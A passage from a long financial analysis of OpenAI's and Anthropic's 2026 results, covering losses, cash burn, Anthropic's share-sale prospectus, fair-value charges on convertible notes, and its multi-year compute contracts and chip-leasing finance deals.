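| Third quarter | 10.0 | 10.9 | 109% |

The first row comes from *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analysis for the research firm PitchBook. The other rows come from Jin's Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Second-quarter revenue is calculated from the loss and the margin.

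OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including pay in shares, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. This larger figure is the right one to compare with Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter and with OpenAI's audited loss for 2025. On that basis, OpenAI lost $1.35 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $1.60 in 2025.

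Cash burn rose much faster than these losses. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*. By December it expected to burn $45 billion over the full year, 80% more than it had forecast in February. That leaves about $41 billion for the last nine months, or nearly $14 billion a quarter. The burn was well below the operating loss in 2025, but in 2026 it is likely to exceed the adjusted operating loss, which will be about $39 billion if the fourth quarter resembles the third. Fakti's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026) attributes the faster burn mainly to computing infrastructure, new technology and competition.

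OpenAI is in no immediate danger of running out of money. It raised $122 billion in a round announced in March, and Fakti reports that it held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September.

OpenAI forecasts that it will burn $40 billion in 2027 on revenue of $105 billion. In February it expected to burn $57 billion on revenue of about $62 billion. Its forecast for the combined burn in 2026 and 2027 has barely changed, from $82 billion to $85 billion, but the new forecast depends on revenue tripling in a year. Annualized revenue was flat at about $50 billion in the autumn. If growth resumes in January, annualized revenue will have to rise about 11% every month, to roughly $175 billion by December 2027, for the year's revenue to reach $105 billion. That would be a 3.5-fold increase in 2027, compared with a 2.3-fold increase in the first eleven months of 2026.

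OpenAI expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, to be between 52% and 67% in the coming years. At those margins, each $10 billion of revenue below forecast would add $5 billion to $7 billion to its cash burn, and more if OpenAI had already committed to the computing capacity.

The longest forecast, which the Financial Times found in a July presentation, covers 2026 to 2030. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that OpenAI expected revenue of $840 billion, spending of $856 billion on computing and infrastructure, and other spending of $262 billion, which leaves negative cash flow of $278 billion. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI was on track to exhaust its March funding by 2028.

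Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that $278 billion was an improvement on the $305 billion OpenAI projected in May. The longer-term trend is very different. The first three rows below add up the yearly forecasts The Decoder lists, and the last two are from Stan.

| Date of forecast | Total cash flow, 2026 to 2030, $ billion |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | +14 |
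| Third quarter of 2025 | −69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | −179 |
| May 2026 | −305 |
| July 2026 | −278 |

The documents may define cash flow differently, but that is unlikely to explain a swing of almost $300 billion. OpenAI has forecast its revenue much more accurately than its costs. Its 2025 revenue beat the forecast by $100 million, and it now expects revenue of $35 billion for 2026 instead of $30 billion.

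### What the compute totals count

OpenAI's spending plans have appeared as several totals that measure different things.

| Reported | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | More than $1.4 trillion | Infrastructure commitments "in the coming years", with no end date |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Planned compute spending by 2030 |
| February 2026 | $665 billion | Training and running models through 2030, from internal forecasts |
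| Later in 2026 | About $750 billion | Projected compute spending through 2030, after new cloud contracts |
| July presentation | About $856 billion | Computing power and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, which Fortune (2026) reported, compares totals for different periods, so it does not mean that OpenAI cancelled $800 billion of contracts. The larger total has no end date, while the smaller one covers spending only through 2030, and many contracts run longer. In February, for example, OpenAI expanded a $38 billion agreement with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*. If OpenAI spends the extra money evenly, about $40 billion of it falls after 2030 and is left out of the smaller total.

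The later increase is at least partly real. Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*, a Wall Street Journal story, attributes the rise from $600 billion to $750 billion to new agreements with cloud companies. It also reports that the spending caused tension between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Friar. The further rise to $856 billion is harder to interpret because that total includes "infrastructure" as well as computing power, and Stan warns that the categories may not match.

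Stan argues that spending could rise while the burn forecast fell because partners finance much of the construction. Partners do carry some of the cost. Nvidia agreed to back the first phase of a data centre project in Ohio with up to $105 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). OpenAI has agreed to take up to about 8 gigawatts of capacity there, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028. Such an arrangement can move OpenAI's payments to later years. But Stan measures the change in forecast compute spending from February and the change in forecast cash burn from May. Both forecasts rose when measured from February, so there is less of a mismatch to explain.

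Rolfes puts OpenAI's total infrastructure obligations at about $1.2 trillion and acknowledges that the underlying figures overlap. His schedule of committed compute spending rises from $15 billion in 2026 to $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028. He warns that the 2028 amount exceeds projected revenue of about $62 billion, but that revenue figure was OpenAI's February forecast for 2027. Rolfes also describes $665 billion as cumulative cash burn, but it is the forecast cost of training and running models before subtracting revenue.

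### Does each model pay for itself?

Optimists argue that a lab can lose money every year even though each of its models is profitable. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion training a model. The next year, customers pay $5 billion for it and serving them costs $2 billion, so the model has made $1 billion after training costs. That same year, the lab spends $6 billion training a successor and reports a $3 billion loss. On this view, the loss comes from investing in a bigger model, and profits will appear when training costs stop growing so quickly.

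OpenAI's 2025 accounts give little support to this argument. OpenAI had $5.57 billion left after paying the cost of revenue, but it spent $7.3 billion on sales, marketing and administration, so it would have had an operating loss of $1.73 billion even if it had done no research. Leaving out share-based pay and credits might turn that loss into a small surplus, but not one large enough to repay $19 billion of research and development.

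Epoch AI, a research group, tested the argument on GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August to December 2025. Customers buy access to several models at once, so Epoch AI counted all of OpenAI's revenue in that period, about $6 billion. Computing to run the models cost $4 billion. A share of the year's sales, marketing and administrative costs, in proportion to revenue, would add about $3.4 billion. With that included, the models lost more than $1 billion before recovering any of their training costs.

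This calculation is somewhat harsh because some of the research behind GPT-5 also went into its successors. A model that stayed on sale longer would also have more time to earn back its cost, but competition keeps that time short. OpenAI's sales surged after GPT-6 and stalled after the weak debut of GPT-6.2, which suggests that a lab must keep releasing better models to keep its customers. If so, much of its training spending is closer to upkeep than to optional investment.

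Sceptics sometimes overstate their case too. Rolfes estimates that OpenAI loses $40 to $50 a month on each paying user, but he spreads the company's losses, including research, over its subscribers, so the estimate is a poor guide to what one more subscriber costs. He also uses a gross margin of 33% and calculates that OpenAI needs about 54% to break even at $30 billion of revenue, or 42% at $100 billion. The audited accounts imply a margin of 43% for 2025. The 33% is an adjusted figure that must count more costs as part of serving customers, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI had to buy expensive capacity at short notice that year when demand exceeded its expectations. Both margins are below what Rolfes thinks OpenAI needs at its present size, but the audited one is much closer.

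The optimistic reading also depends on OpenAI being able to slow its training if investors lost patience. In February it expected training to take nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion it planned to spend on models through 2030. OpenAI can cut its research budget, but it would still have to pay for any computing it has bought under non-cancellable contracts.

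## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and its $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, although its business brought in more cash than it spent. Both facts became public on 26 October 2026 in Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus for its share sale. The loss is among the largest that any company has ever recorded for six months, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

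The October version left third-quarter revenue blank, and some suspected that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) argues that this is unlikely, because a company with something to hide could have ended its accounts at 30 June instead of leaving blanks. From 13 November, the June accounts would also have been too old to use for the share sale. Anthropic supplied the missing quarter on 2 November in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). These figures are unaudited, according to the German stock report *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). The shares sold at $83 each and began trading on 19 November, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

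### Revenue and losses since 2023

| $ billion | Revenue | Operating loss | Fair-value charge | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 0.39 | 2.98 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 8.06 | 34.3 | 42.0 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.29 | 0.69 | 72.4 | 80.7 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 0.57 | 21.9 | 23.3 |

Most figures in the first four rows come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and the charges for 2023 to 2025 come from Hindustan Times. The last row comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), except for the charge, which is the nine-month total in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) minus the half-year figure.

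Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was $1.76 per dollar of revenue, more than OpenAI's $1.60. Without the $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz*, a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, it would have been $1.43. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was 4 cents per dollar of revenue.

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, between April and June. Its operating loss for the six months from January to June was $693 million, so it must have lost $1,667 million ($974 million + $693 million) between January and March.

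### How a rising valuation becomes a loss

Suppose a start-up with 90 million shares borrows $100 million on a convertible note, which the lender can exchange for 10 million shares. Each share is worth $10 at the time, so the right to those shares is worth the $100 million lent. The start-up records the note as a debt and updates it to market value whenever it publishes accounts. The table leaves out interest.

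| Date | Share price | Value of the note | Loss booked | Cash paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up issues the note | $10 | $100 million | none | none |
| End of the first year | $25 | $250 million | $150 million | none |
| Middle of the second year | $60 | $600 million | $350 million | none |
| Lender converts the note | $60 | becomes shares | none | none |

The start-up has booked $500 million of losses without paying anybody. When the lender converts, the $600 million moves from debt to shareholders' equity and the charges stop. If the share price falls before then, the start-up books a gain, so its reported results improve even though its prospects are getting worse.

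The charge reflects a cost to the other shareholders. If the start-up had waited until its shares were worth $60, it could have raised $100 million by selling 1.67 million of them. The lender instead gets 10 million, and the extra 8.33 million are worth $500 million, equal to the total charges. However, the start-up might never have reached $60 without the loan. If it had sold 10 million ordinary shares for $10 each, it would have given up just as much but booked no loss, because companies do not restate the value of shares they have already sold.

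Anthropic's $72.4 billion charge covers convertible notes, derivative liabilities (obligations whose value depends on something else, such as a share price) and simple agreements for future equity (SAFEs), under which an investor pays now for shares issued later. Anthropic has booked such a charge every year since 2023, and another $21.9 billion in the third quarter, although Muppidi and Hirsch call the $72.4 billion a one-time charge. More could follow, because Anthropic can still issue up to $77 billion of new convertible notes to Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, according to Hindustan Times.

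Thezvi recommends treating the existing notes as already converted. This makes sense for anyone valuing the company. They can ignore the charge as long as the share count includes the noteholders' shares, because subtracting the charge as well would count the same cost twice.

The charge does not account for the whole net loss. Together, the charge and the operating loss come to $73.1 billion, which leaves $7.7 billion, eleven times the operating loss. Most press reports did not mention this remainder. CNN Chile lists $10.4 billion of "other" expenses for the first nine months, mainly from recording the assets and liabilities created by Anthropic's financing agreements with partners.

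### Four results for the same six months

| First half of 2026 | $ billion | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | −80.75 | −0.69 operating loss − 72.39 fair-value charge − 7.67 other items |
| Operating loss | −0.69 | 16.29 revenue − 16.98 costs |
| Adjusted operating profit | +1.62 | −0.69 + 2.31 costs left out |
| Free cash flow | +3.45 | 3.93 cash from operations − 0.48 equipment |

The net loss measures how Anthropic's accounts changed for its shareholders, including the rising value of what it had promised to investors, so it is a poor guide to whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of the business. The operating loss shows that they very nearly did in the first half of 2026, even with research included.

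According to Nolan, the adjusted profit excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions. These came to $2.3 billion. In the third quarter, Anthropic reported an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The difference is about $3 billion in excluded costs, which is large enough that shareholders should take it into account.

Free cash flow is the best of the four measures for judging whether Anthropic needs outside money to pay its current bills. It was positive, which also helps Anthropic in negotiations, because a lab that can pay its bills without an investor's money can refuse the investor's terms. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, was surprised by how little equipment Anthropic had bought, given what SpaceX spends.

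Cash from operations was $4.6 billion better than the operating result. Share-based pay and donations explain half of this difference. About $1 billion more was interest on Anthropic's savings, and the rest probably reflects timing, such as customers paying in advance or bills that Anthropic had not yet paid.

Free cash flow may not stay so high. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* gives $6.6 billion of operating cash flow for the first nine months, which implies about $2.7 billion in the third quarter, but Anthropic's cash and short-term investments grew by only about $0.2 billion in that quarter. The other $2.5 billion may have been spent largely on equipment, since Tully reports that Anthropic has started buying the chips for some data centres instead of leasing everything.

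### Compute costs and slowing growth

Comparing the filings gives a quarterly record of how much revenue Anthropic earned from its compute. Some of the figures are calculated by subtracting one period's total from another's.

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 2.0 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth on previous quarter | 48% | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | 2.9 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
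| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.69 | $1.41 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result, $ billion | −2.8 | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than half of its $12.65 billion of operating costs, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Its compute and infrastructure spending fell from $1.60 for each dollar of revenue that year to less than 50 cents by the second quarter of 2026.

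The improvement partly reversed in the third quarter. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports Anthropic's two main reasons for the operating loss. The company bought $5 billion of computing capacity at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and it booked $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. The $5 billion was the full price of the capacity and about half the quarter's compute bill. The extra cost of buying at short notice was an unknown part of that sum, though *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) treats all of it as extra cost.

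Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute had improved, as the company said, from about $0.68 a year earlier, but it was lower than in the second quarter. The second quarter may have been unusually good because computing was scarce. Anthropic said that customers wanted more computing than it had available, and a company in that position has few idle machines to pay for. When new capacity arrives, it has to pay for the machines before customers fill them. Anthropic expects its margins to fluctuate for this reason, and to buy more short-term capacity in the near future.

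Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). The quarterly increase also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. But revenue had grown by 48% in the last quarter of 2025, so the faster growth in the first half of 2026 was the exception.

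A shortage of compute would explain some of the slowdown, because it limits how much Anthropic can sell. Thezvi blames weaker products, saying that customers disliked several Claude releases just as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. He adds that business use may also dip in the summer. New data centres would solve a shortage, but they would make things worse if customers were leaving for better models. The evidence so far does not show how much each explanation contributed, since a lab can lack capacity for its popular models and still lose customers who dislike the others.

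### Few customers, many through rivals

Hindustan Times reports that 48% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 went through cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run these marketplaces, also compete with Claude.

These sales are costly. Anthropic's fees to partners, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion in a year. That is about twice the $1.3 billion that the 2025 proportions imply for the half-year, so partners probably took a larger share than before, or some of the fees were for other services. If all the fees were deducted from revenue, Anthropic's net revenue for the half-year would be about $13.6 billion, which is still more than OpenAI's $12.4 billion, but only by about $1.2 billion.

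Five customers provided about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each. Anthropic did not name them, and it is unclear how much of their spending went through the cloud marketplaces. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that revenue was even more concentrated in 2025, when two customers accounted for nearly a quarter. Losing one of the five would, on average, cut revenue by about 5%, much less than the company added in the third quarter.

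The wider customer base has grown quickly. Financial Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Around 250 brought in at least $10 million. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. That figure reflects strong demand over the past year but is a weak guide to the next, because many of these customers can cut back at any time.

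Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found had broken its usage rules. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says these probably include other labs that train their models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. At the third quarter's level of sales, 5% to 7% is $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter, more than that quarter's operating loss. Anthropic would therefore lose substantial revenue by enforcing its rules strictly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that the November filing gave no further detail on how distillation affects revenue.

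### Where press figures disagree

Some press figures don't match the filing. Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, but the filing lists $112.4 billion of cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion of short-term investments, a total of $131.7 billion. Asianet Newsable wrote that third-quarter revenue rose from about $11.5 billion a year earlier, but that was the previous quarter's revenue. The year-earlier figure was $1.4 billion, so the article implies that revenue grew by half in a year when it grew twelvefold.

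Other differences come from timing. Before the November update, Bloomberg reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11%, according to thezvi. The filing gave $16.96 billion and 15%. Reuters reported first-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion, and the Wall Street Journal reported $4.8 billion. Subtracting second-quarter revenue from the half-year total supports the Reuters figure.

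Business Standard makes a more misleading mistake when it describes Anthropic's 2025 operating loss as excluding "writedowns" of liabilities. Writing down a liability reduces its value, which would give the company a gain. Anthropic had to increase the value of its liabilities, so it booked a loss.

### The case against the valuation, and the case for it

Before the listing, some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances at an investor event, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). By 4 December the shares had risen to $126, which made the company worth about $1.66 trillion, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*.

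That value leaves out shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Mint reports that a subsidiary's 847 million shares are slightly less than 5% of the total when promised shares are included. That total is therefore at least 16.9 billion shares, worth $2.1 trillion at the December price, or about 60 times Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion in the year to September.

If Anthropic eventually kept a quarter of its revenue as profit and investors valued it at 25 times its annual profit, it would need about $85 billion in profit on $340 billion in revenue to be worth $2.1 trillion. That is five times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and it would need still more to give investors a return for waiting. Anthropic has grown faster than that before, but it warned in the prospectus that growth could decline and that it expected its losses to continue.

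Sceptics also point to the bills ahead. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion under purchase and lease contracts in the year to September 2027, according to CNN Chile, while a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace would be $68 billion. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said early in 2026 that an AI company could go bankrupt if it planned for sales to grow tenfold a year and they grew only fivefold, according to Hindustan Times. Growth of 47% a quarter would multiply sales by 4.7 in a year. Amodei was describing a lab that buys too much capacity, whereas Anthropic had too little in the third quarter, but the capacity arriving in 2027 and later could turn out to be too much.

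Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) described Anthropic as spending more than it earns. Thezvi considers it profitable, citing its second-quarter operating profit and positive cash flow. He quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which noted that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion. On this count it had used only $9.4 billion, which SemiAnalysis called probably the most efficient growth of any business in the history of capitalism. OpenAI, by comparison, expected to burn $45 billion in 2026.

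The comparison is less impressive given the timing. Anthropic held only $20.3 billion at the end of 2025, after using up almost $13 billion of the roughly $33 billion it had raised. It must have raised about $108 billion in the next six months, and had hardly any time to spend that money. Cash flow has improved since 2025, but most of the money in the bank reflects investors' enthusiasm.

The better argument for Anthropic is that it would be profitable without its research spending, whereas OpenAI would have made an operating loss in 2025 even without its research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used more than two-thirds of its compute, about $6 billion worth, for purposes other than serving customers, mainly training and research. Without that spending, its $0.7 billion operating loss would have been a profit of more than $5 billion. Anthropic also took 60.1% of spending on AI tokens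 in one week of October in data from the payments company Ramp, which cover a slice of American business spending, according to Daily Sabah (2026).

Anthropic could quickly make large profits by cutting its research, but they might not last. If thezvi is right that a few disappointing Claude releases slowed its sales, Anthropic has to keep improving its models to retain its customers, as OpenAI does.

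## Anthropic's computing suppliers, who are also its investors and rivals

Anthropic needs more and more computing capacity to keep improving its models, and it rents most of it. Its largest suppliers include companies that own shares in Anthropic, sell Claude to their own customers and develop competing models. Anthropic has to pay most of its suppliers for years, even though many of its customers can stop paying at any time.

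### The contracts

The table lists the contracts that Tom's Hardware collected from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus. A TPU (tensor processing unit) is an AI chip that Google designs with Broadcom's help. Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that rent out Nvidia chips.

| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | 161.2 | Five-year leases | No, except on a default |
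| Google | At least 114.5 | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | To May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | Into 2033 | Only if Nscale delivers late or breaks the contract |
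| Lambda | 41.3 | Into 2034 | Partly |
| AMD | More than 20 | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaks the contract |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | 125 to 150 (estimate) | Deliveries 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |

The Google and Amazon figures are minimums. If Anthropic spends less than $110 billion with Amazon, it must pay the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. The SpaceX figure is a maximum, which Anthropic will reach only if it keeps the capacity until 2029.

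Anthropic's minimum commitments were still rising in November. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports that the commitment to Google rose to $121.3 billion and the one to Microsoft to $47.2 billion. Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a building, so either Lambda or Anthropic can now cancel $34.9 billion of their contract. Neither has done so, and Anthropic said it had no current plans to.

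### Why the totals differ

| Published total, $ billion | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 417 | Agreements signed since the end of 2025 |
| 518 | Contracts with six partners in a September draft |
| 542 to 567 | The $417 billion plus the TPUs for 2028 to 2031 |
| 630 | Seven cloud and equipment-lease contracts |
| 782 to 807 | Every contract in the October prospectus with a stated amount |
| 900.9 | All purchase commitments and leases in the November filing |

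Hindustan Times cites Bloomberg for the $417 billion figure. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, citing Fortune, instead dates these agreements to before the end of 2025. This cannot be right because Anthropic had only about $55 billion of minimum purchase commitments and about $50 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the end of that year.

Reuters took the $518 billion figure from a confidential draft. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* breaks it down into $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for SpaceX, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for AMD. Within weeks, the maximum for SpaceX had risen by $36 billion, and the public prospectus also included Nscale and Lambda.

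The $807 billion figure mixes minimums, maximums and estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating it as fixed liabilities.

Anthropic put the total at $895.4 billion on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*) and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. According to The National Law Review, the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of likely payments with no fixed amount, which would take it above $1 trillion. The contracts with fixed amounts in the first table add up to $637 billion, so at least $250 billion must come from agreements for which the October prospectus gave no amount.

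These payments stretch over almost two decades. Anthropic expects to pay $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That includes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year for the following three and a quarter years.

### What "70% non-cancellable" means

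Tully calculated that Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion in seven contracts. The seven are probably those with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, which total $637 billion. The first four total $431 billion, close to Tully's $441 billion. Anthropic would owe the noncancellable amount even if half its customers left, as long as the suppliers delivered.

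Reuters put the non-cancellable share of the earlier $518 billion at 80%, or about $414 billion. That share later fell to 70%, but Anthropic's fixed payments rose to between $431 billion and $441 billion. The percentage fell because the new total included more contracts that Reuters and Tully did not count as fixed, mainly the larger SpaceX deal.

Tully's 70% probably understates how tightly the contracts bind Anthropic. Anthropic can leave the Nscale contract only if Nscale fails to do its part, not if demand falls. The SpaceX contract and the $34.9 billion portion of the Lambda contract are the only large commitments Anthropic can drop by choice, and together they make up about a quarter of the $637 billion.

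### Investor, supplier, reseller and competitor

Amazon has invested or promised to invest about $33 billion in Anthropic. Some reports put the amount already invested at $13 billion and others at $18 billion, probably because Amazon had paid another $5 billion in the meantime. It pays the rest in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, according to Mint. Google has invested about $23 billion of a total of about $43 billion, and the remaining $20 billion depends on performance targets.

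Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its chips and data centres, resell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, and compete with it using their own models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and could favour their own models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Microsoft has the same four roles but a smaller investment. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from it, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*.

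| Party | What it could threaten | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | To withhold $15 billion, promote other models or refuse extra capacity | Custom for its chips and growth in a stake worth over $100 billion |
| Google | To withhold $20 billion, promote Gemini or refuse extra TPUs | Custom for its chips and growth in a stake worth over $100 billion |
| Anthropic | To give its next contract to another supplier or hold back new models from a marketplace | Access to customers who provide nearly half its revenue |

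The stake values come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and use the listing price of $83 a share.

Amazon's stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic discourages it from doing anything that might ruin the company, but does much less to stop it from charging more for computing. If Amazon charged an extra $1 billion, its share of Anthropic's loss would be about $90 million, leaving it about $910 million better off.

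The minimum payments protect Amazon and Google from the hold-up that the printing-press owner faced. Amazon has built a campus, Rainier, for Anthropic's models, and without a minimum, Anthropic could demand a discount once it was built. Anthropic has less protection, because the price and quantity in a contract do not cover the extra capacity a fast-growing lab will want later. It warns investors that its business could be harmed if the computing it gets from suppliers is "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

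The conditions on Amazon's and Google's remaining investments gave the two companies more leverage when Anthropic had less cash. At the end of 2025, Anthropic held $20.3 billion, so $15 billion from Amazon would have been a large addition. By the end of September 2026, it held $131.8 billion and had less reason to accept unwelcome terms for the same money.

Amazon's formal rights in Anthropic are weak. Its shares carry no votes, it has no seat or observer on the board, and it cannot own more than 12% of the company. Its influence comes mainly from the computing it sells to Anthropic. In Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), Veni Dhir, an investor at ADP Ventures, said infrastructure companies were the biggest guaranteed winners. Their contracts do guarantee revenue, but their profit depends on the cost of building the capacity.

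### How Anthropic rents chips that lenders paid for

Anthropic has found a way to get tens of billions of dollars of chips without buying them or borrowing the money itself. It uses a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for a single transaction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the first of these deals, which raised $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems:

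1. The vehicle borrows from investors and uses the money to buy racks of chips.
2. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and the vehicle uses its rent to pay interest and repay the debt.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold.
4. If the sale does not raise enough, Broadcom covers the senior lenders' remaining loss, up to about $29 billion.

Two senior groups of lenders lent $30 billion with Broadcom's support. A junior group lent $4.5 billion without it, and the vehicle repays this group last. If Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle still owed $20 billion to senior lenders and $4.5 billion to junior ones, and the racks sold for $12 billion, the senior lenders would receive the $12 billion plus $8 billion from Broadcom. The junior lenders would get nothing.

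The larger senior group, which lent $24 billion, earns 5.75%, while the junior group earns 8.5%. Without the extra protection, the $24 billion would therefore have cost up to $660 million a year more in interest. The actual difference would be smaller, because senior lenders would charge less than junior ones even without Broadcom. The support matters because credit-rating agencies have less confidence in Anthropic, whose bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi.

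A second deal, for $63 billion, followed in October 2026. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports that about $43.5 billion of it is senior debt with Broadcom's support. The remaining 31% appears to have no such support, up from 13% in the first deal, so lenders may have become more willing to rely on Anthropic and the chips' resale value.

Google provides similar support for data centre buildings. Five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres that they will lease to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Lenders still charge 7.75% interest at one site, Lake Mariner, which Epoch AI thinks partly reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

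Anthropic's promise to pay rent makes these loans possible, though Anthropic is not the borrower in any of the deals. The five-year rent commitment is nearly as binding as a debt, so any count of what Anthropic owes should include it.

These arrangements also give Anthropic some of the power that Keynes attributed to large debtors. If Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would face a bill of up to $29 billion on the first deal alone and would have good reason to accept lower rent instead. During a chip shortage, Broadcom could take the racks back and rent them to someone else. Anthropic would have more leverage in a glut, when Broadcom could not do this, but by then Anthropic would probably be in trouble itself.

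### Off by a year

Amodei warned that a lab can go bankrupt by overestimating its growth, and that being "off by a year" about when the growth arrives would be enough.

Suppose a lab had $10 billion in revenue last year and expects that to triple every year. It has $40 billion in cash and signs fixed compute contracts for the next three years. Its other costs are 20% of revenue. The table shows what happens if revenue grows as expected, if the same growth starts a year late, and if revenue only doubles each year.

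| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute payments | 20 | 60 | 180 |
| **As planned:** revenue | 30 | 90 | 270 |
| Cash at year end | 44 | 56 | 92 |
| **One year late:** revenue | 10 | 30 | 90 |
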